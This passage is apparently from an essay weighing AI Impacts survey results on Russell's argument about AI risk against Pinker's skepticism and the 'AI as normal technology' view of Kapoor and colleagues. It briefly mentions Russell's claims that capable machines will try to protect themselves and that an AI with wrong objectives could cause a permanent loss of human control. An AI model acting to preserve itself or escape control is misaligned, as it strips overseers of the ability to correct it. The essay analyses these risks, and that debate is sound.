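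Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare the surveys. The answers about Russell's argument followed the same pattern in 2022 as in 2023, and in 2016 researchers had rated the problem as less important, less urgent and less difficult. Other answers changed over the same period:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | Somewhat above 15% | 17% | 15% |
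| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Median chance that human-level AI turns out extremely well | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance that it turns out extremely badly, such as by human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. In October 2025, its *FAQ* about its methods described the results as coming soon, so the 2023 figures were still the latest then.

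These answers show that most of the researchers who responded did not regard Russell's argument as a fantasy, but not that Russell was right and Pinker wrong. The researchers were not asked whether wrong objectives could threaten humanity, and someone who shared Pinker's views could consistently call such objectives a moderately important problem. The passage also contains two claims, that objectives may not match human values and that capable machines will try to protect themselves, so a single answer doesn't show what a researcher thought of each.

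The surveys are even weaker evidence of whether the argument persuaded anyone. Everyone who answered the question had just read Russell's words but no reply to them. AI Impacts could have measured persuasion by asking one random group about the problem before showing them the passage and another group afterward. The change since 2016 might reflect Russell's influence, but AI also changed a great deal in those years.

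Some of the other answers support Pinker. In 2023, 55 percent of those asked thought that concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. When respondents rated eleven worrying scenarios, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh by the share who called it an extreme concern, below scenarios including false information, the manipulation of public opinion and authoritarian control.

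The survey's estimates of extinction risk are less reliable than they look. AI Impacts asked one group for the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5 percent. It asked another group for the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control AI, and the median was 10 percent. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting. They also cite a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues, in which AI experts gave a median chance of 3 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave 0.38 percent.

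People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to take part. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, which limits this bias. AI Impacts found that people who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median answer as everyone else, 5 percent.

None of these numbers is reliable enough to establish how large the risk is. But even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is nearly four billion times as large as the one in a trillion in the gerbil calculation. Pinker therefore can't fairly say that the worry depends on multiplying an infinitesimal chance by an infinite loss, though he can still argue that the experts are mistaken.

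### A moderate view that expects powerful AI

Pinker's moderate position depended partly on doubts about how capable AI would become. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also hold a moderate view, but they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their view builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay counts technologies as transformative as electricity and the internet as "normal".

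Kapoor and colleagues call advanced AI transformative, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think how fast people and organizations change will limit AI's effects on society more than AI's capabilities will. They place themselves between those who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and those who want to keep existing institutions as they are and make the technology fit them.

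Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risks to patients. Pinker would recognize this as a case where the physical world limits how fast people can gain knowledge. Kapoor and colleagues also ask how people could make the trials faster, for instance by doing more of the testing on computers. Pinker used the limits on AI mainly to reassure readers, whereas Kapoor and colleagues see those limits as something people can study and change.

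Clinical trials are slow partly because people choose to protect patients, and a machine with the wrong objective, like the one in Russell's cancer example, might not respect that choice. Slow institutions are therefore good evidence that AI's benefits will spread gradually, but weaker evidence that every kind of harm will.

Kapoor and colleagues don't rely on slowness alone. They want many defenses against AI's risks, including but not limited to alignment, and they call societal resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected. A hospital with backup records, for example, can recover from a cyberattack. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think it is enough to make each model safe or keep it from people who would misuse it. They have founded a research organization, STABL, to work on these questions.

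They think that institutions provide stability but need serious reform, whereas Pinker credits existing norms and institutions with making technology safe. Russell might reply that resilience helps only when people can recover from the harm, and that they could not recover from a permanent loss of control.

Resilience eases the conflict over Pinker's worry budget. In the 2023 survey, 73 percent of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. Better outbreak detection and vaccine production would make a country safer from those viruses and from natural pandemics, which were already on Pinker's list.
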